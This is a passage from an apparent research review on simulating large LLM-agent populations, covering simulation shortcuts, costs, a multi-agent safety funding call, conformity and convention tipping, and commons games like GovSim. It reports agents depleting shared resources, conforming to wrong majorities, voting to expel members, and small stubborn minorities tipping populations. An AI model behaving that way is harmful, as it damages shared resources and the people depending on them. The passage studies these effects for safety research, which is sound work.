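Giving one agent's answer to a whole group can remove the individuals who determine the outcome. In Granovetter's example, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, and everybody ends up rioting. Suppose a program sorts the crowd into ten groups by threshold, asks one person from the middle of each group, and gives that person's answer to the other nine. The person asked in the lowest group has a threshold of about 5 and won't start a riot. The program gives the same answer to the person with a threshold of 0, who would have started it, and so predicts no riot.

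Zheng and colleagues built in two safeguards against this type of error. The program always directly questions the agents with the most unusual profiles. It also questions a random sample of the agents that copied an answer, and uses the errors it finds to correct the totals. For instance, if the sampled agents choose an option four percentage points more often than the copied answers implied, the program adds about four points to that option. In a test with 10,000 agents and an equal number of calls, this correction lowered the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019.

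But the correction applies only to the reported totals. The copied answers stay in the simulation and influence what other agents see in the next round. The first safeguard also protects only unusual profiles, and an agent with an ordinary profile can still show rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 100,000 would do something drastic, or 100 in a population of 10 million. With about 26,000 calls per round, and if the 100 are spread evenly, there is a 23 percent chance that the program calls the model for at least one of them in a given round. Even then, the agent's neighbours will mostly follow the majority of the nearby prototypes, so the behaviour is unlikely to spread to the others who would have shown it.

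Giving several agents the result of a single language-model call also changes the outcome when the model's answers are random, because the agents no longer choose independently. In the two-server experiment, nine agents that independently choose the large server with probability 0.74 complete 7.40 jobs on average. If they share one call, all nine choose the large server 74 percent of the time and complete 6 jobs; otherwise, they all choose the small one and complete 2. The average falls to 4.96 jobs, although each agent's probability of choosing either server is unchanged. Programs that store replies and reuse them for identical prompts, as Guan and colleagues do to reduce the number of calls, can have the same effect.

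Researchers can also save money by replacing the language model with a cheaper one. In distillation, they collect many answers from a large model and train a small model to imitate them. Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a conversation would change the listener's opinion, and used it for their billion agents. They also compared five types of small model on the statement that AI will cause mass unemployment. All five scored between 0.75 and 0.77 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but their errors in the share of conversations that change the listener's opinion ranged from 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points.

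A model that predicts individuals about as well as its rivals can still be much worse at predicting totals for the population. This happened even between versions of a single network from different stages of training. On the question of a city on Mars, the version with the best accuracy score, 0.843, misjudged the share of changed opinions by 7.1 points, while a version with a score of 0.835 was off by 2.5. Guan and colleagues recommend choosing among the most accurate versions by how well they reproduce the totals. They also replaced the large model with the small network step by step in a population of 10,000, and opinions followed a similar course whether the small network made none, half or all of the decisions.

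That test is better evidence than their finding that five runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01 percent. All five runs used the same small network, so any mistake in it would recur in each one. The network also always gives the same answer to the same inputs, whereas the original model's answers sometimes vary. Guan and colleagues suggest that a small language model, which can also vary its answers, may preserve more of this variety.

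Researchers can also let only some agents act in each step. In Light Society, the best-connected 20 percent of agents are influencers, and 1 percent of those are active in each round, which is 2 million out of a billion agents. This is realistic for social media, where most users are silent most of the time. It is less suitable for simulating bank runs or overloaded servers, which happen when many agents act at once. If the nine agents in the two-server test had chosen one after another and seen the current queue, they could have avoided the collision.

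The last method is the mean-field approximation. Instead of reading messages from other agents, each agent gets a summary such as "60 percent of the population supports the proposal". For 1,000 agents, one conversation between every pair would take 499,500 conversations, while a summary takes one calculation. However, agents that receive only a summary can't form local clusters, and a persuasive individual counts no more than anyone else. In Guan's six networks, the same agents became more sceptical in dense networks than in sparse ones, but a summary of the whole population would have left out the differences between the six networks.

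APS takes an intermediate approach and gives each agent a summary of its own neighbours' decisions. This keeps the network but still omits the arguments the neighbours might have made.

A researcher who wants to know average opinion in a large, stable population can probably accept these losses. They are much more dangerous in safety research, which often studies rare actions and the moment when many agents do the same thing. In a simulation of an AI population, replacing the model also means researchers are no longer testing the system that a company deploys.

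### What a run costs

Providers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is a little shorter than an average English word. If every agent acts in every step, the cost of a run is

cost = agents × steps × tokens per step × price per token.

Prices vary widely between models, and output usually costs more than input. In a simple example, the average price is $1 per million tokens, and the simulation runs for 100 steps, with 2,000 tokens per step for the prompt and reply together.

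| | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one run | 200 million | 200 billion |
| Cost of one run | $200 | $200,000 |
| Cost of 100 replicates at each of 20 settings | $400,000 | $400 million |

A single run with 1,000 agents is cheap, but researchers need replicates and parameter sweeps to trust the result, and these are expensive. With a rule-based model, they can run these on a laptop. At the same price and prompt length, the full simulation that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison would cost $160,000, and their shortcut would cost $420. The shortcut saved proportionally less time, taking 27 hours instead of nine and a half days, because sorting the agents and passing answers around also takes time.

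Memory can quickly increase the cost of a simulation. If each step adds 200 tokens to an agent's history and every prompt includes the whole history, this adds an average of 9,900 tokens per prompt over 100 steps. The cost for 1,000 agents then rises from $200 to nearly $1,200. Memory windows and ranked retrieval avoid this growth, so researchers sometimes choose them for financial reasons as much as scientific ones.

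Agents that resemble current commercial products cost even more to run. An agent that reads documents and calls several tools might use 50,000 tokens per step on a model that costs $5 per million tokens. A 100-step run would cost $25,000 with 1,000 such agents and $25 million with a million.

A large population is worth the expense when its size affects the outcome. This happens when rare individuals matter, when something spreads through a network, or when small groups behave differently from large ones, as in Macy and Evtushenko's noisy crowds. Guan and colleagues ran the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to a second, the amount triples on the way, and the second decides how much to return. They report that the difference between younger and older senders became more pronounced in larger populations, and count this among the benefits of scale. But the players interact only in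 pairs, so adding more pairs gives a more precise estimate of how the language model plays each role, as a larger survey would, without showing anything new about how a society behaves.

### What funders want from testbeds

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, offered up to $10 million for technical research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google's charitable arm supported the offer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes the target as large ecosystems of agents that many actors have built and deployed. Projects can last one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, exploratory projects can receive up to $300,000 and more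 ambitious ones up to $1 million. Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

The call covers four areas. One is building testbeds, simulated environments in which researchers can study agents and compare safety measures. Another is the science of agent networks. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for models that predict how a population's abilities and instabilities vary with its size, diversity and pattern of contacts, and whether there are "phase transitions", which are sudden changes at a critical threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that the tools to predict, measure and monitor such changes are lacking. The remaining areas are infrastructure, such as ways for agents to prove their identity and make binding commitments, and methods for overseeing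 deployed agents.

The funders treat testbeds as the first bottleneck, because without them it is hard to compare results in the other areas. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists five requirements:

- A testbed should scale to a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- It should capture the behaviour of the most advanced AI agents and not a coarse abstraction of it.
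- Researchers should be able to state under which conditions its results apply to real deployments, and under which they don't.
- It should let them study dangerous collective behaviour without letting it escape.
- Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results.

The first two requirements conflict because of cost. At the prices assumed above, a $1 million grant spent entirely on model calls would pay for 40 runs with 1,000 tool-using agents each. A single run with a million of these agents would cost more than the funding call's whole budget. The foundation therefore invites work on smaller, distilled models that could stand in faithfully for advanced agents.

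Guan's results suggest that this will be difficult. The small network in that study only had to predict which of three opinions a listener would hold, and it predicted individuals well but still made large errors in the totals. A stand-in for an agent that uses tools over many days would have to imitate far more, including the agent's rare mistakes. Researchers could sensibly use the stand-in for wide parameter sweeps and then repeat the most interesting cases with the original model.

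The foundation also wants principled methods for using data from real deployments to design environments and to test whether simulated results hold outside the simulation. This data could replace many of the guesses in a simulation, such as how many agents run on the same model, how often they act and whom they contact. Companies that run agents hold most of these records, so outside researchers will need their cooperation.

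Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* rules out "toy systems", including simple repeated games and auctions, unless applicants have a credible method for extending the results to realistic agents with tools and lasting memory. This is reasonable for a call about deployment, but a strict reading would exclude some inexpensive and informative work, such as the two-server test, which used a very simple game.

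The call also excludes projects on the concentration of power and on inequality between those who deploy agents, which it treats as a separate agenda. Researchers who want to simulate gradual disempowerment may therefore need other funding, though they could use any testbeds the funded projects produce.

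## How agreement forms and tips in a population of agents

A group of AI agents can settle on a common choice even when none of them has a reason to prefer it. Researchers have studied this mainly with very simple games, because in such games they can measure how one agent responds to the others and use that to predict what the whole group will do.

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) describes one such game, in which agents choose between two meaningless letters, k and z. Half the agents start with each letter. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's previous letter, and the program picks another agent. The agents have no memory and aren't shown their own current letter. They get no reward for agreeing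 and no instruction to agree, although the prompt calls the others "your friends".

Groups of 50 agents that each chose ten times on average reached full agreement in all 20 simulations when they ran on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, but never when they ran on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The majority force

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent is to choose the first letter at each possible division of the group. They describe the division by m, the share of agents with the first letter minus the share with the second. An evenly divided group has m = 0, a 60 to 40 split has m = 0.2, and a unanimous group has m = 1 or −1. The measured probabilities roughly follow

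P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. When β is 0, agents choose at random whatever the others do. When the first letter leads by 60 to 40, an agent picks it 62 percent of the time if β is 1.2, and 77 percent of the time if β is 3.

This is the same curve that Macy and Evtushenko used for their error-prone rioters, with everyone's threshold set at half the crowd. It also appears in the Curie–Weiss mean-field model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the average of all the others. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that every model tested follows this curve. In the 2025 version of the paper, the one exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

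The formula also predicts where a group will end up. An agent picks the first letter with probability P(m) and the second with probability 1 − P(m), so the average lead among new choices is the difference between the two, which is tanh(βm). The group stops changing when new choices reproduce the existing lead:

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this condition. If β is 0.8 and one letter gets a lead of 0.1 by chance, new choices have an average lead of tanh(0.08), or about 0.08, so the lead shrinks and eventually disappears. At this β, no other value of m solves the equation. If β is 1.2, the same lead of 0.1 produces new choices with an average lead of about 0.119, so it grows. It stops growing near m = 0.66, because tanh(1.2 × 0.66) is about 0.66. Roughly 83 percent of the agents then hold the same letter, and which letter depends on chance. The threshold is β = 1, because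 tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm when the lead is small.

### The critical group size

A lasting majority is not the same as full agreement. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent still picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. The group will reach unanimity quickly only if this number is around one or less, which requires

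β > ½ ln N.

De Marzo and colleagues get the same threshold from a longer calculation of the group's random fluctuations. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Above it, the time to full agreement grows slowly with group size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so large groups practically never agree.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force became weaker as the group grew. The critical group size, at which the force is only just sufficient, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Öz reports the same limits from the journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), which covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, all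 released in 2023 or 2024.

In another simulation, a group split in two whenever its members failed to agree. A group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B kept splitting until the resulting groups were small enough to be stable. One of them, with 25 agents, agreed quickly.

Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning had larger critical group sizes. De Marzo and his co-authors compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is weak because Dunbar's number does not come from people choosing letters from a list. The standard for agents is also very strict. In a group of 1,000 with a majority force of 2.5, about seven agents would dissent at any time, so the group would count as too large to coordinate even though more than 99 percent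 of its members agreed. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents.

Newer models may not have the same limits. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew. They also used a different prompt and opinions with real content, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Even a constant force would limit the size of group that can reach full agreement. If β stayed at 3, the critical group size would be about 400.

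### Agreement without an overview

Agents can also reach agreement when each sees only one other agent at a time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, which researchers had previously run with human players. The program draws two agents at random, and each picks a name from a list of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes its last five games, with both players' choices and the points, and an instruction to maximise its own score. It includes no mention of a wider population.

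Agents that guess at random match one time in ten and lose 35 points per game on average. But in populations of 24 agents running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all agents were using the same letter by about round 15. Populations running on Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. Agents in this game don't have to read a longer list when the population grows, which may be why size does not hinder agreement as it did in the game with k and z.

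Populations settled on some letters much more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they always settled on A because individual agents strongly preferred it. Other cases were harder to explain. In a game with only the letters Q and M, populations of agents running on Llama 3.1 70B tended to settle on M, even though individual agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, which is not significantly different from half.

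Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to the way agents react to past games. After one game, agents nearly always repeated their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not, and neither letter had an advantage yet. In the third game, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, but an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, agents chose M in 56.3 percent of third games. M then appeared in more successful games, which led more agents to use it.

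Flint Ashery et al. describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias, but the individual agents are unbiased only when their memory is empty. After certain histories, a single agent already prefers M, and a tester who supplied those histories would find that preference. By contrast, no test of single agents could have revealed the problem in the two-server experiment.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of testing into a simulation method. They limited the game to two words, so an agent that remembers five games can have only 1,365 different histories. For each history, they recorded how likely the language model was to choose each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate very large populations without calling the model again, and the results closely matched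 those from simulations that did call it.

They tried eleven pairs of words, many of them related to social groups, with four language models. Interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' preferences, sometimes reversed them and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Single agents running on Llama 3.1, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". With "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same tendencies in all four models, but populations running on Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", and those running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

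Larger populations were also more predictable. A few chance matches can put either word ahead in a small population, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses decides the result. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents for one pair of words in Llama 3.1 to about 10,000 for another pair in Qwen. Researchers who ran many replicates with 24 agents could therefore see a variety of outcomes that would disappear in a large deployment.

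### Committed minorities

Once a population has agreed on a name, it normally keeps it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how many dissenters it takes to make it switch. They filled every agent's memory with successful games using one letter, then added a committed minority, meaning agents that always play the other letter.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent in Llama 3 70B, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67 percent in Llama 2 70B. The thresholds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay within this range. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents that began with the less favoured letter switched to the other one without any committed agents.

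Much of the variation came from the collective bias. A convention that the population would rarely have chosen was easier to overturn, because its users tried the alternative more often. Differences in procedure also affect the comparison between models. Llama 3 70B agents remembered three games instead of five. For the other models, the researchers counted only changes within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

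In comparable laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. AI agents have no single threshold, because it depends on both the language model and the convention. To find out how easily a few compromised agents could change a deployed population's habits, an operator would have to test that population for changes in both directions.

### Groups of people and agents

Deployed agents often work alongside people, so the two may form conventions together. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired the players at random and showed them all the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in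 meaning. Human players earned more money for more similar descriptions. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones or how many.

The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. The last column below gives the average similarity of the players' final descriptions.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
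| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

In mixed groups of people and agents, a few agents slightly improved agreement, a larger share disrupted it, and a large majority restored it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' descriptions, which started out much more alike than the people's and changed less over time. When there were three agents, they mostly adapted to the people. With eight or twelve agents, the people adapted to the agents more than the agents adapted to them, but neither side adapted fully. With 18 agents, the six people largely adopted the agents' way of describing the figure.

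The two groups with the strongest agreement described the same figure differently. The group with three agents typically used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 for a purely geometric description to 1 for a vivid comparison with something real, the group with three agents averaged 0.80 and the group with 18 averaged 0.05. People in the group dominated by agents also reported less agreement with the final description, even though they had ended up using it.

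Soon after the final words first appeared, agents used them roughly one and a half times as often per head as people did. Chen and his co-authors write that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7 percent of these words, but their measure adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50 percent means equal use per head. The agents had more influence than their numbers would suggest, but much less than a raw share of 60.7 percent would mean.

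The larger problem is that each row of the table represents a single group, since there were too few participants for a second. The reported significance tests compare players within these groups, so they can't show how much two groups with the same composition would differ. Granovetter's crowds showed that they could differ a great deal. The drop at one third has some further support, because two more groups of 16 people and eight agents also agreed poorly when the researchers told the agents to be either more accommodating or more stubborn. A group with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 0.73, which Chen and colleagues attribute to that model's less consistent descriptions. The evidence for the other shares is weaker, and the paper's recommendation of a particular share of agents for real groups is premature.

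Chen and colleagues list three limits of their study. An abstract figure leaves out sensitive content, emotional investment and differences in power. Random pairing leaves out the communities and opinion leaders of real social networks. All their agents came from one family of models, so the shares at which agreement breaks down and recovers may differ for other families.

### From letters to beliefs

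People rarely care whether a group says k or z. To study opinions with real content, De Marzo and colleagues repeated the list experiment in 2026 with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Six of the pairs were harmless, like pizza and pasta. The researchers added one term to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here h is the agents' bias. A positive h has the same effect as an extra lead for the first opinion.

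If the majority force is strong enough, a group can get stuck on an opinion its members would otherwise reject. When β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 69 percent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the equation has a stable solution at m = −0.87, where about 94 percent of agents still hold the second opinion. With β at 2, a group can remain stuck as long as h is below about 0.27.

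More than 60 percent of the pairs fell in the range where this can happen for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. When Gemma agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on the first. When 90 percent started with the second, nearly all groups stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

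In the gender example, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn ones were removed. In the energy example, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to tip the group.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned and conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee collective safety. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they define misalignment as a departure from the opinion a group would choose from an even start, which need not be the opinion people would want it to hold. By this definition, a group stuck on pasta could be misaligned. Flint and colleagues use a similar definition but say that it does not directly correspond to conflict with human values. The stuck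 groups also got stuck only after the researchers either gave the disfavoured opinion a large majority at the start or added stubborn agents.

A more basic doubt is whether the agents in this experiment have opinions in the ordinary sense. An agent does not see its own previous choice and remembers nothing, so it has no position to defend. Someone with a firm view on abortion would not form it afresh each time from a list of what others think. The agents also can't give reasons, abstain or hold a view weakly. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that include many of these features, with opinions on a graded scale or on several connected issues. In some of these models, people listen mainly to those who already agree with them, or move further away from those who don't, and both tendencies can keep a population divided. Leaving out these tendencies probably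 makes agreement look easier to reach than it would be on a contested question.

The researchers had good reasons for these omissions. In the first study, De Marzo and colleagues found that many models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", which hid the effect of the majority. When the options were letters instead, the remaining bias was small enough to cancel by swapping the two at random. Chen's team likewise used an abstract figure to separate the effect of the agents' numbers from that of a topic. Flint and colleagues also had a practical reason, since longer conversations cost more and produce too many possible histories to analyse. They tested a version in which agents briefly justified their choices, and larger populations still showed a stronger bias.

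In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo, who expects that goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents gain by agreeing, as in the naming game, but less so when they work for people with opposing interests, or when they do better by making different choices, as in the two-server test.

Models can conform even when a question has a correct answer. Dolan describes a related preprint in which models judged simple images, for example which of two lines matched a third in length. Alone, they were always right. When told in the prompt that a group had chosen the wrong line, they often gave the wrong answer too, and did so more readily if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" instead of "kids" or "chatbots". Because the researchers invented these groups, the experiment shows how a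 model responds to a mistaken majority, but not how often interacting agents would produce one.

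## Shared resources, bargaining and prices

In the games with letters and names, no agent lost anything by agreeing with the rest. Agents that share a resource or sell in the same market can gain at each other's expense, and their behaviour then depends on the payoffs and instructions the experimenter wrote. If the resource collapses or the sellers form a cartel, the cause could be the language model, the rules of the game or the wording of the prompt. The most useful experiments change one of these and hold the others fixed.

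### A lake with five fishers

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces them, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons:

S(t + 1) = min(100, 2 × [S(t) − H(t)]),

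where S is the stock and H is the total catch. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is gone for good. An agent's reward is the amount it catches, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

The group can catch 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 11 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month.

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
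|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The group catches 195 tons in total, when it could have caught 600 over the year. The damage accelerates because any shortfall in the stock doubles each time the fish population doubles.

A single agent still has a reason to take too much. If it catches one extra ton from a full lake, next month's stock is 98 tons, and the group has to catch two tons less to refill the lake. If the agents share that reduction equally, the agent that overfished loses 0.4 tons after gaining one.

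Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. They ran each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the other models never did, and many exhausted the resource in the first month. All of these models are now obsolete, but the accompanying tests are still informative.

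When the agents could not talk, the four best models overused the resource by 22 percent more than when they could. Adding a newcomer whose prompt told it to care only about its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53 to 33 percent. Piatti and colleagues also asked agents to choose a catch on their own, and even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also survived longer in the group. Much of the failure therefore came from poor foresight in individual agents, which a single-agent test could have found.

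Another test added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues interpret the sentence as a prompt to universalize, or ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives the sustainable limit, so some models may have followed a number they could not work out themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a paper on coordination between agents, leaves the sentence out of its version of GovSim because it would give the agents reasoning they had not done themselves.

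### The same sums in a different story

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model. Every model they retested from the original study had the same pass or fail result. They then added a scenario, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, where housemates have to remove trash before it makes their home unliveable.

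Of the models Curvo and colleagues tested in the household scenario, eight had failed in the fishing scenario. Five of those eight survived the full year in every household run. GPT-4o-mini had emptied the lake in the first month of every fishing run, but it always kept the house habitable. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models avoid losses more eagerly than they seek gains. They also saw agents in the house discuss a rota, as people do for chores, which the fishing agents never did. If either explains the difference, a survival rate in GovSim measures a model's response to a story about fishing as well as its ability to share.

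The payoffs matter at least as much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubled each round after they drew from it. When all agents were equal, five of the six models with tabulated results (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B) always kept the pool going for 12 rounds. The sixth, o4-mini, sometimes failed.

This looks like great progress for GPT-4o-mini, but Borah's payoffs make restraint much easier. In each round, an agent that takes an amount z receives

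payoff = z/3 + (what is left in the pool)/4.

Taking $3 therefore earns an agent 1 point, but it immediately loses 0.75 points from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 0.25 points. In GovSim, by contrast, agents earn nothing from fish left in the lake until somebody catches them. Under Borah's formula, the group would earn the most by taking nothing, because a dollar in the pool is worth three times as much to the group as a dollar taken out.

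Borah then kept this formula and changed who held power. In one version, a "king" moved last and could take everything the other three had left. GPT-5, which had survived every run before, now survived none, and its pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o still survived every run. In a milder version, a "boss" moved last but faced the same limit as everyone else. GPT-5 survived all of these runs and GPT-4o-mini survived none. Survival therefore depended on both the rules and the model. Each version had only five runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

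### Newer models

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, repeated the five-fisher simulation with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. He added a rule that each agent needs seven tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

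When the lake could support 50 tons a month and the group needed 35, the fishery lasted 12 months with at least one agent left in 29 of 40 runs. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run with all five agents surviving, while Claude Haiku 4.5 destroyed the lake in every run, after 2.6 months on average. Groups of Mistral Large 3 never ruined the lake but caught so little that most of their members starved, which would not show up in a survival rate for the lake alone.

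The typical mistake has also changed. In 2024, weak models often failed because individual agents took far too much. In Rehm's runs, a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable catch, but the agents' combined catch exceeded that limit in about a fifth of the months. The requests for computing power described earlier also looked moderate individually but added up to too much.

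Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Approved laws could limit catches, move savings or expel a member. When there were enough fish, the number of runs in which nobody starved rose from 21 to 30 out of 40. This increase would be statistically significant as a single test, but not after Rehm's correction for six comparisons.

In another version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. Without laws, agents starved in every group during the year, and with laws only one group in 40 avoided starvation. Restraint in using the lake could not have fed all five agents, so this failure is mostly due to the environment. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 tons that it could distribute by law, 11 of 40 groups succeeded, ten of them with all five members. Eleven groups also succeeded when the models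 were allowed extended reasoning, but all 11 had expelled members.

To isolate the effect of the prompt, Rehm showed agents the same expulsion law many times and changed a single sentence beside it. When the law would expel the voting agent and fish were scarcest, 34 percent voted yes with no added sentence, 91 percent after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5 percent after a reminder of their own interest. The ballot's layout also affected the votes. Agents approved a law 8 percent of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview did not show it. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had generally not overlooked it. It would be hard to infer from such votes that a model has any fixed willingness to sacrifice itself or others.

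*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the agents from the effect of the payoffs more cleanly. Four copies of a model act as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. They can store energy, reduce their demand, or draw on a shared reserve that regrows fastest when it is about half full. Each is told to keep its own supply going, and they can't communicate.

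The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrows. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when the households' total demand was no higher than its maximum regrowth rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 percent, all three drew the reserve down and left themselves with less energy in later rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what purely selfish optimisers would do under the same rules. Optimisers that valued the next round's supply at 95 percent of the current round's sustained the reserve, so the payoffs had not forced anyone to deplete it. The language models behaved more like optimisers that care much less about the future.

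That comparison is a big improvement on counting collapses because it shows that agents with the same selfish goal could have done better. Impatience could explain the difference, but so could a lack of information. The calculation uses the exact law of regrowth, while the agents never saw the ratio of demand to regrowth, so they may have cared about later rounds without knowing how much damage they were doing.

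### Handing cooperation down

Unlike restraint in a fishery, which benefits the agent that shows it at least a little, giving in the donor game is a pure loss unless another agent later rewards it. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses this game to study whether a population of agents can develop a norm of generosity over several generations.

Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them, one as donor and one as recipient, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. If both have 10 units and the donor gives 5, the donor ends with 5 and the recipient with 20. The roles alternate over 12 rounds, and the program chooses pairs so that no agent can repay an earlier partner. A donor can judge the recipient's reputation by the share the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had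 given before, and the same information for one partner further back.

Before the game, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. After the game, the richer half of the population survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own modified versions. The process runs for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes see this as an idealised model of users replacing an underperforming assistant with a new one.

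The study measured cooperation by the agents' average final wealth, which greatly magnifies small differences in generosity because gains compound every round. If every agent always gives half, they finish with about 394 units on average. If they give 60 percent, they finish with about 931, and if they give everything, with 30,720. A steep rise on a graph of wealth may therefore reflect a modest change in behaviour.

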